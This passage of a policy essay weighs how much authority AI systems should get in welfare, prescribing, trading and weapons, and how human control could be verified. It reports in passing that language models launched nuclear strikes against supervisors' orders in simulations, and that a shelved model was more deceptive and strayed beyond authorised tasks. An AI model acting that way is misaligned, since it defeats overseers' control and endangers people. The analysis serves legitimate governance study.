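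Court staff might benefit more than the students did, because they have less time. However, this is evidence only for AI advice, since attorneys and judges would still make every decision. A court that builds its work around such software may also find it harder to change its own rules later, a problem Worledge and colleagues do not solve.

Combining AI with ordinary checks also worked better in a simulation of American food aid. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) modelled an AI system that flags likely payment errors for staff to correct. When staff reviewed only the flagged cases, between 17 and 21 jurisdictions met the target for reducing errors, depending on how many errors the AI detected. When staff also reviewed some unflagged cases in the usual way, they caught errors the AI had missed, so the number of jurisdictions meeting the target rose to between 25 and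 27.

### When reviewers add more errors than they remove

Reviewers can also change a correct decision to a wrong one. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* cites research showing that human involvement tends to make an AI's decisions less accurate when the AI is better than people at the task. In its example, a doctor who is right 80% of the time may be unable to tell reliably when a system that is right 90% of the time has made a mistake.

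The overall effect of review depends on three rates:

Errors after review = e × m + (1 − e) × w

Here e is the AI's error rate, m is the share of its errors that reviewers miss, and w is the share of its correct decisions that they overturn. Suppose the AI gets 5% of cases wrong and reviewers miss 60% of those errors.

| Correct decisions wrongly overturned | AI errors missed | Errors added by reviewers | Total errors |
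|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| 4% | 3% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| 1% | 3% | 0.95% | 3.95% |

The reviewers in the last two rows catch the same share of the AI's errors, but they make the service worse in one row and better in the other. They introduce as many errors as they fix when they wrongly overturn about 2.1% of correct decisions. If the AI's error rate fell to 1% and they still caught 40% of its errors, they would have to wrongly overturn fewer than 0.4% of correct decisions, or about one in 250, to improve the service.

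An office therefore needs to count both the errors a reviewer catches and the errors she adds before it decides whether to keep her. If it counted only the errors caught, the reviewer who raises the total to 6.8% would look as useful as the one who lowers it to 3.95%. If a reviewer adds too many errors, the office could require a second opinion before anyone overturns the AI, instead of removing review.

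### Why average accuracy cannot settle the question

The formula counts every error equally, but some do far more harm than others. Suppose the AI proposes stopping 100 benefit payments and is wrong about 5, and that wrongly stopping a payment does 10 units of harm while wrongly continuing one does 1. Without review, the errors do 50 units of harm. The reviewers who wrongly overturn 4% of correct proposals would leave 3 wrongful stops and wrongly continue 3.8 payments, for 33.8 units of harm in total. Their review increases the number of errors from 5 to 6.8 but reduces the harm by about a third.

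More accurate decisions can also do more harm in total if there are more of them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that approves applications. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half, for instance from 40 (4% of 1,000) to 60 (2% of 3,000). Los Angeles could face the same problem, since Worledge and colleagues note that debt buyers may use AI to file more lawsuits.

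Two systems with almost the same accuracy can need different amounts of supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To make both equally reliable, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's. This could happen if one system gives clearer signs of when it is likely to be wrong.

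Accuracy also depends on who defines the right answer. Robodebt's software calculated averages exactly as officials intended, so it was highly accurate by their standard. Similarly, a surveillance system built to identify a president's critics would be more dangerous the more accurately it did so.

### Scattered errors and shared faults

Two systems with the same long-run accuracy can also fail in very different ways. Suppose a benefits office decides 96,000 claims a year. One AI system gets 1% wrong at random, which is about 18 claims a week. Another normally makes no errors but has a 1% chance each year of a fault that makes every decision that year wrong. Both average 960 wrong decisions a year.

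The office can handle the scattered errors through appeals. If a fifth of the people affected appeal, it receives about four appeals a week. The shared fault produces about 1,850 wrong decisions a week, for a total of 7,400 if the office takes four weeks to stop it. If a fifth of those people appeal and the office can hear 50 appeals a week, the last of them will wait about seven months. Staff also have to take over new claims while they clear the backlog.

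One advantage of a shared fault is that the office can correct it everywhere once somebody finds the cause. It could recheck all 7,400 decisions without waiting for appeals, whereas scattered errors have no common cause to find. Stopping the fault after four weeks instead of a year also prevents more than nine-tenths of the wrong decisions. The second system could therefore be the better choice for an office that watches for unusual patterns, can suspend the system and can repay people quickly. It would be a terrible choice for controlling weapons, because nobody can compensate people killed by mistake.

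Somebody has to look at the whole system to find a shared fault. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) illustrates this with a tool that transcribes and evaluates job interviews but makes more transcription errors for some applicants. A recruiter who suspects a problem can ignore one applicant's evaluation, but only an overseer responsible for the whole system can switch off the evaluations for everyone.

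### What the ability to go back is worth

An institution seldom knows in advance whether delegation will work. Suppose an AI system has a 70% chance of saving €10 million a year and a 30% chance of doing €30 million of damage a year, and the institution needs a year to find out which. If it cannot then reverse the delegation, over five years it gains €50 million in the good case and loses €150 million in the bad one. On average it loses €10 million, so it should not delegate.

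Now suppose the office can return to manual work after the first year for €5 million. In the bad case it loses €35 million instead of €150 million, and on average it gains €24.5 million. Even if it spent €2 million a year on keeping staff practised in manual work, the average gain would be €14.5 million. Paying for fallback capacity can therefore make delegation worthwhile.

The ability to go back is worth much less if the office is slow to notice the damage. If the office took four years to notice, about as long as Robodebt ran, it would lose €2.5 million on average even before paying for the staff. It may also be unable to undo what has already happened. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists among the ways agents fail cases where operators restore the system to an earlier state but its effects on the outside world remain.

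### Three positions on autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues accept that more autonomous agents can be more helpful and efficient, and that robots could spare people dangerous work such as bomb disposal. But they argue that risks to safety, privacy and security grow as people give up control, and they see no clear benefit in the last step to full autonomy. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control.

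The main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and discovered the mistake. The example supports keeping people in control of nuclear weapons, but it also shows that they need more than one warning system to check, because an officer who had only the faulty system's display would have had little reason to doubt it.

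Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, reach a similar conclusion through twelve arguments, ranging from job losses and bias to human extinction. They reject the idea that the rule should expire once AI improves, because some of these arguments would still apply. They also answer six counterarguments:

| Counterargument | Adewumi and colleagues' reply |
|---|---|
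| People are a bottleneck, so removing them would speed up progress | Removing them would leave people redundant and reduce their own autonomy |
| Developers can make AI friendly to humanity | Many already try, and their training methods can produce flattery or cheating |
| Laws and companies' safety measures control the risks | These are welcome but do not guarantee safety |
| Agents can learn to cooperate with people's goals | An agent that can change its goals may stop cooperating |
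| A truly autonomous agent would be ethical | People are autonomous and often behave unethically |
| AI can never become fully autonomous | Tests in which models pursued goals of their own suggest that it might |

The reply about bottlenecks is incomplete because it covers the people whose work AI would replace but not the patients waiting for treatment. The reply about safety measures applies a standard to them that human oversight does not meet either. But the replies about friendly and cooperative AI are right that good behaviour so far does not guarantee that an agent will keep the same goals.

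A ban on full autonomy would also still allow some agents to make decisions that no person reviews. Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints", while Adewumi and colleagues define it as one that sets its own objectives without responsible human oversight. An agent that decides every benefits claim using a fixed set of tools meets neither definition if a responsible person supervises it, even if nobody looks at individual claims. Adewumi and colleagues let developers and others involved choose the form of oversight for each use, so applying their rule still requires many separate judgements.

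Others would restrict autonomy only in selected roles. Forethought's proposal for limits in the military, intelligence and law enforcement fits this approach, as does Bengio and colleagues' 2024 warning, which concerned key societal roles and exceptionally capable systems. This approach leaves companies free to automate most work and concentrates inspectors where failures would be worst. It also lets a legislature set limits before anything goes wrong. But choosing the roles is difficult. A model that drafts letters for one office poses little risk, but if a thousand offices rely on it, a fault could disrupt them all, and a list of sensitive roles might not include any of them.

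A more permissive approach is to judge each system on its performance and give it more authority as the evidence accumulates, as Utah is doing with its acne app. This avoids denying people a better service because of a general fear of AI. It also puts the burden of proof on the institution, as Green proposed for public algorithms, and can block simple programs that a ban on advanced AI would miss. Robodebt, for example, would have failed a trial in which independent officers checked its debts against payslips.

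However, past performance is a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. Showing with 95% confidence that a system causes a disaster in fewer than one in a million cases would take about three million cases without one. A good record is also weak evidence that a system won't be deliberately misused. An obedient AI soldier could perform perfectly for ten years and then follow a leader's order to clear a parliament.

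A government could combine these approaches by using evidence of performance to decide most cases and setting fixed limits where one failure would be too severe or no trial could reveal the danger. A ban makes most sense for agents that can remove the limits on themselves, because evidence gathered under those limits would no longer apply.

### Prescribing, benefits, trading and force

Five criteria help to decide how much authority an AI system should have: how severe a mistake would be, whether someone can reverse it, how many cases one fault can affect, whether the people affected can contest the decision, and who could take over the work.

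| | Medical prescribing | Benefits | Trading | Use of force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | From a rash to death, depending on the drug | Loss of income and possibly a home | Large financial losses | Death, or the start of a war |
| Reversibility | Stopping the drug prevents further harm | The office can repay money but not restore a lost home | Exchanges can cancel some clearly mistaken trades | None |
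| Shared failure | All patients with a similar condition may get the wrong drug | One faulty rule can affect every claimant | Programs can set each other off within seconds | Every copy of a weapon may mistake the same vehicle for a target |
| Contestability | Patients can ask a doctor if they suspect a mistake | Claimants can appeal if they understand the decision | Firms can complain to the exchange or sue | The person under attack cannot appeal |
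| Fallback capacity | Doctors, after a wait | Officers, if the office has kept enough | A halt in trading | Soldiers, who may be too slow against missiles |

Whether an AI system should prescribe depends on the drug. It can reasonably prescribe from a short list of mild creams after a supervised trial, since mistakes are rarely serious and patients can see a doctor instead. For heart medicines or opioids, a doctor should decide until trials with real patients show that the system is safe. Microsoft's results are not enough to show this, because naming a disease is different from choosing a drug and a dose. Delay is also dangerous, so if someone is about to run out of a medicine they already take safely, the system could issue a few days' supply while a doctor reviews the renewal.

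For welfare benefits, the criteria support letting an agent approve claims while an officer decides whether to stop payments. The greatest remaining risk is a single fault repeated across many claims. After each update, the office could use the new version for a tenth of claims for two weeks and compare its results with the old version's. A fault that affected every claim the new version handled would then produce about 370 wrong decisions in that time instead of 3,700. The office would still need officers who could take over from the agent and letters that claimants could understand.

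Trading is the easiest of the four roles to delegate almost completely. Programs react faster than people can, and having a person approve each trade would remove that advantage. The direct losses are financial, and a market can usually stop for a few minutes without much harm. The main danger is that many programs fail together, so trading needs automatic limits on each firm and market-wide halts. Regulators should still be wary of an agent that can rewrite its own trading software, since it might also remove its limits.

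The use of force does worst on most of these criteria, but there is a case for delegation even here. A ship's automatic missile defences have a narrow task, operate for a short time and fire at objects that are unlikely to be carrying people. A weapon that searches a town for enemy fighters has none of these advantages, so a person should approve each target. People should also make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and they should have several independent sources of warning to consult.

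Adewumi and colleagues cite the philosopher Riesen, who makes a moral case for autonomous weapons that "reliably adhere to the laws of war". Such weapons might kill fewer civilians than frightened or vengeful soldiers. Adewumi and colleagues object that Riesen does not say whose laws the weapons should follow or how anyone could verify their reliability. Extensive testing might verify reliability on lawful missions, but it would not remove the danger of giving one leader an army that never refuses an order. A country that bought such weapons would therefore still need soldiers or independent officials who could stop their use.

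## Whether restrictions can hold under competition

A country that keeps people in command of its weapons may face a rival that does not. If the rival's drones choose targets in one second while the country's own drones wait thirty seconds for an officer to decide, the country must accept the disadvantage, make up for it in some other way, or remove the officer. Civilian activity may move abroad to avoid a restriction. If traders needed a person's approval for every trade, they would start using exchanges in other countries.

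Restrictions that survive ordinary competition can still give way in a crisis. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states all joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which Russia never joined. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the five decided they might need mines to defend their borders, and left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. The treaty permitted this, since members may withdraw with six months' notice.

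Some restrictions are much less exposed to competition. A benefits office cannot lose its claimants to a foreign rival, so a country can require a human officer to decide before a payment stops, whatever its neighbours do. Competitive pressure is strongest on armed forces, trading and AI development. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that a state that slows its own AI development risks falling behind, so restraint can last only if states are able to check on each other. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have proposed an international halt to advanced AI development.

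### The package proposed in 2024

Bengio and colleagues wanted rules that governments could agree on even if they disagreed about how fast AI would advance. Strict requirements would take effect automatically when AI reached set levels of capability, and would relax if progress slowed. A legislator who thought dangerous AI was decades away could vote for such rules without giving up much, because she would not expect the strict requirements to apply until then.

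Developers of the most advanced systems would carry the burden of proof and would have to present a safety case, a structured argument that identifies the hazards and shows that the system will stay within set limits. Its claims must be falsifiable. For example, a developer might claim that officers can halt a benefits agent within an hour, and an inspector could test this by asking them to do it. Bengio and colleagues put the burden on developers because tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out. Governments would decide how much risk was acceptable and have experts examine the case.

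Governments would also be ready to require a licence before anyone began developing an exceptionally capable system. Developers and owners would be liable for harm they could have foreseen and prevented. Liability makes a firm bear more of the damage it causes, and in the earlier two-firm example, how much of the damage a firm bore determined whether it kept human review.

Several governments have since enacted parts of this package, mainly the parts that give them information:

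- **Triggers.** Since August 2025 the EU has required developers of the most powerful new general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California passed a law the same year that makes large developers publish their safety plans and protects whistleblowers.
- **Licences.** Neither law requires permission to develop a model. China requires a security assessment and registration before a company offers a chatbot to the public, but much of the assessment concerns what the chatbot says.
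- **Liability.** The EU withdrew a proposed law on AI liability in 2025. Its revised product liability rules cover software sold from 9 December 2026, including AI, but only for harm such as injury or damaged property. They would not compensate a claimant for a wrongly stopped benefit.
- **Safety cases.** Developers covered by the EU and Californian laws must document how they manage risks, but they do not have to convince a regulator before releasing a model.

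The EU and Californian triggers also rely mainly on the amount of computing used to train a model, which is easier to measure than capability, but thresholds based on it become outdated. The EU presumes that a model poses serious risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a level of capability that takes 10²⁶ calculations to reach today would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years, well below the EU's threshold.

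None of these laws automatically restricts what a model may decide in a societal role once it becomes more capable. The EU limits such uses through separate rules on high-risk systems, but it has postponed those rules, and they exclude the military.

### How to prove that a person decided

Arms inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a treaty that banned one of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable measurement exists for AI.

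Inspectors can count AI chips, but this mostly helps limit the training of new models. By Barnett's figures, training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. Inspectors who knew of every large data centre could therefore miss a small one that runs an army's targeting system. Even if they found it, they would still have to determine whether an officer chooses the targets or merely confirms the system's choices.

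Records of how people work could provide some evidence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI that writes and tests software, proposes measuring how long reviews take, how often reviewers overrule the system, how many planted faults they catch, and how quickly they can halt it in a drill. The table applies similar measures to a military command post.

| Evidence | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
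|---|---|---|
| Log of each approval, with the officer's reason | Who approved what, and when | Officers can paste in standard reasons, and the army can edit the log |
| Staffing levels | The most time officers could have spent on each target | Officers may be present but do nothing |
| Response times | Reactions too fast for a person to have approved them | The army can build in a delay |
| Rejections compared with the system's errors | How many errors must have got past the officers | Officers can reject a few targets at random |
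| Planted errors | Whether officers notice mistakes | Officers may be more careful during an inspection |

Suppose the post approves 2,400 targets in a day and always has four officers on duty, giving them 5,760 minutes in total. If a proper check takes ten minutes, they can properly check at most 576 targets, whatever the log records. If the system was wrong about 120 targets and the officers rejected 12 of its proposals, at least 108 errors got through, even if all 12 rejections were correct. An inspector would need an independent way to find out how many errors the system made, such as investigating the strikes afterwards.

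These figures can disprove human control more easily than they can prove it. An approval that takes half a second shows that nobody considered the target, but an officer who takes ten minutes may have spent them on something else.

Planting false targets to see whether officers reject them comes closest to proving that they check what the system recommends. But no army would let a rival feed false targets into a live weapons system, so inspectors would have to run the test in an exercise with invented data. They would learn whether officers can catch the errors, but the officers may act differently in a war. An army could also remove the approval step with a software update after the inspectors left, which would be much faster than rebuilding a banned missile.

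Fujimoto and Benz suggest that states should agree on which parts of their military AI to open to inspection, such as code, training data or logs. States will be reluctant, because logs could reveal their tactics and weaknesses. The treaty banning biological weapons has had no formal verification for decades, partly because much of the relevant research also has civilian uses and takes place in private companies. The same is true of AI research, and software is easier to hide than a laboratory. Barnett cites a more hopeful precedent, the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The last treaty in that series expired in February 2026.

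Verification is far easier within one country. If the government granted it the powers, a national auditor could submit false claims to a benefits office without warning, seize its logs and interview its officers.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. A treaty seemed to have wide support in autumn 2026. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). A Peruvian ambassador had just proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years, ending with a draft treaty.

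The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November without agreeing to negotiate an instrument on AI weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft text weakened overnight. At about two in the morning, it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone.

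Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that government experts will work on the instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

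The conference's Swiss president called the result a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate (ICRC, 2026). Løvold's account comes from an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports that states made no commitment to binding rules. It cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have been used in war, though not yet widely.

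Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as they did for mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and move quickly because no opponent would have a veto. But the United States and Russia joined neither treaty and would probably stay out of this one too. The new treaty would bind mainly the states least likely to build such weapons, and the withdrawals from the mine treaty suggest that even some of those might leave if they felt threatened.

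### Why a state might want its rival's officers in command

In September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that five American nuclear missiles were incoming. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged this a false alarm and did not report an attack to his superiors. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Having a person in the Soviet chain of command helped keep the United States safe that night.

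Fujimoto and Benz conclude that each state may be safer if it insists that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons. A state needs no goodwill to insist on this, because an accidental war harms both sides whoever starts it. Suppose each side has a 0.1% chance a year of starting a war by mistake if people are in command, and a 1% chance if AI is. Over twenty years, the chance of an accidental war is 3.9% with people in command on both sides, 19.8% with AI in command on one side, and 33.1% with AI in command on both.

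Even without a treaty, a state in this example has a reason to keep its own people in command. If it automates while its rival does not, its risk of war rises by about 16 percentage points, so it will automate only if it thinks the military advantage is worth that risk. If the rival has already automated, automating adds slightly less risk, about 13 points, and the fear of being outpaced is probably greater.

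The argument depends on AI making more dangerous mistakes than people. Fujimoto and Benz cite experiments in which language models escalated simulated conflicts, and some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders. These experiments used older models in text-based games, so they are weak evidence of how a well-tested military system would behave. If AI eventually gave fewer false alarms than people, a state might prefer its rival to use it. People would still have an advantage after an accident, because an officer can explain a mistake to the other side. An AI's error may be hard to explain, and nobody could promise that it would not happen again.

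The United States and China have agreed on one restriction on AI autonomy. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's account of their meeting in Peru. The statement does not provide for inspections or penalties. Like the US policy on nuclear safeguards, it also allows AI to be used for the work that precedes the decision.

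Despite these gaps, both countries have good reason to keep this promise. A country whose submarines can survive a first strike can retaliate hours later, so it gains little from letting a machine launch within seconds. The incentive to keep such a promise is weaker for drones, because a delay of a few seconds can decide a fight. A promise that suits both sides can hold without inspectors, but the limits that states most want to escape need verification.

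### How dependence weakens later restraint

Barnett argues that if a government postpones restrictions until the danger is clearer, they may be much harder to impose. As AI becomes part of the economy, the armed forces and daily life, the drawbacks of restraint become more visible, while its benefit is still avoiding a disaster that might not have happened anyway. Investors will have put large sums into data centres on the assumption that AI keeps improving. Some people will value AI as a companion or credit it with medical advances, and AI companies will have more money to spend on lobbying.

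Barnett rates this dependence as difficult to reverse, which is less severe than the "almost impossible" rating he gives to the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. He also acknowledges that job losses and misuse could turn the public against AI. The argument is plausible, but Barnett bases it on reasoning about incentives, not on measurements of how dependence has changed votes or laws.

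His proposal avoids part of the problem. It would prohibit training above a set amount of computing but let people keep using existing models, so nobody would lose a service they already had. Restrictions on societal roles do not have this advantage. If a government forbids AI to decide benefit claims after most officers have left, claimants immediately face a backlog that they would not have faced had the law passed before the office bought an agent.

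Barnett concludes that governments should act early, because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. Taken alone, that reasoning could justify almost any restriction, even one with serious drawbacks. His immediate recommendations are more modest and include tracking AI chips, requiring developers to report on their models' capabilities, and opening talks between the United States and China. For societal roles, the equivalent would be to set limits on the AI system and fund fallback staff before signing the contract for it.

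### A ban on superintelligence or limits on roles

American legislators have also proposed much broader restrictions. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which had not become law by early December. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

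A broad ban has practical advantages over limits on AI's roles. Few companies can train the most advanced models, and they need large data centres, so inspectors would have far fewer places to watch than if they had to check every office and army unit. They would not have to judge whether an official had really made a decision. The ban would also take effect before deployment, which matters if a model could escape human control during development, when limits on its role would not yet apply.

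A ban could do great harm by preventing advances in medicine and science along with the dangers. Reason's headline reflects the objection that the precursor traits would cover AI already in use. If the United States acted alone, development could continue elsewhere. The ban would also not cover simpler systems such as Robodebt, and a ruler does not need superintelligence to replace the officials who locate people on a list.

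Limits on particular roles deal with those dangers directly and let doctors and scientists keep using advanced AI. A country can adopt many of them alone. However, legislators have to choose the right roles, and they need inspectors who can verify that human review is real. Such limits also depend on the AI staying within the role people gave it.

The two approaches therefore address different problems, and a country could adopt both. Failures that have already happened justify role limits. The case for a ban depends on how likely developers are to soon build systems they cannot control, and on whether other countries would join.

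### Restraint by companies

Companies can also hold back without a law. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

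This shows that a leading company will sometimes give up a planned release despite strong competition. But the delay was short, as OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). OpenAI had also set the standard, run the tests and made the decision itself, so it could have relaxed the standard if a rival had pulled further ahead. And a decision about releasing a model does not determine which roles customers give it.

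Many companies that use AI have said little about its risks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Of the top 100, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. The table compares some of the risks those 100 companies mentioned.

| Risk | Share of the top 100 companies that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% |
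| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% |
| Loss of human agency, including the delegation of key decisions | 4% |
| Centralisation of power | 0% |
| Competition that leads to unsafe AI | 0% |

Four companies mentioned loss of human agency, all in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications. None of the 21 banks, insurers and other financial companies mentioned it. Across all 24 risks in the study, companies were no more likely to acknowledge the ones that experts considered most severe than the others.

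A company that doesn't mention a risk in public documents may be managing it privately, or its lawyers may have advised against discussing it. A company may also write about a risk and do nothing about it. Of the top 100 companies, 71 reported some measure against AI risks, but rarely in enough detail for the researchers to tell which risk the measure addressed. The sample leaves out developers whose shares were not publicly traded, including OpenAI.

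Saeri and colleagues recommend that companies report on a standard set of risks and what they are doing about each. They cite evidence that after the UK required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% compared with similar European firms. Companies can measure emissions in tonnes, but a reporting rule on delegation would need other measures, such as how many decisions take effect without human review and how long the company would need to return them to staff.
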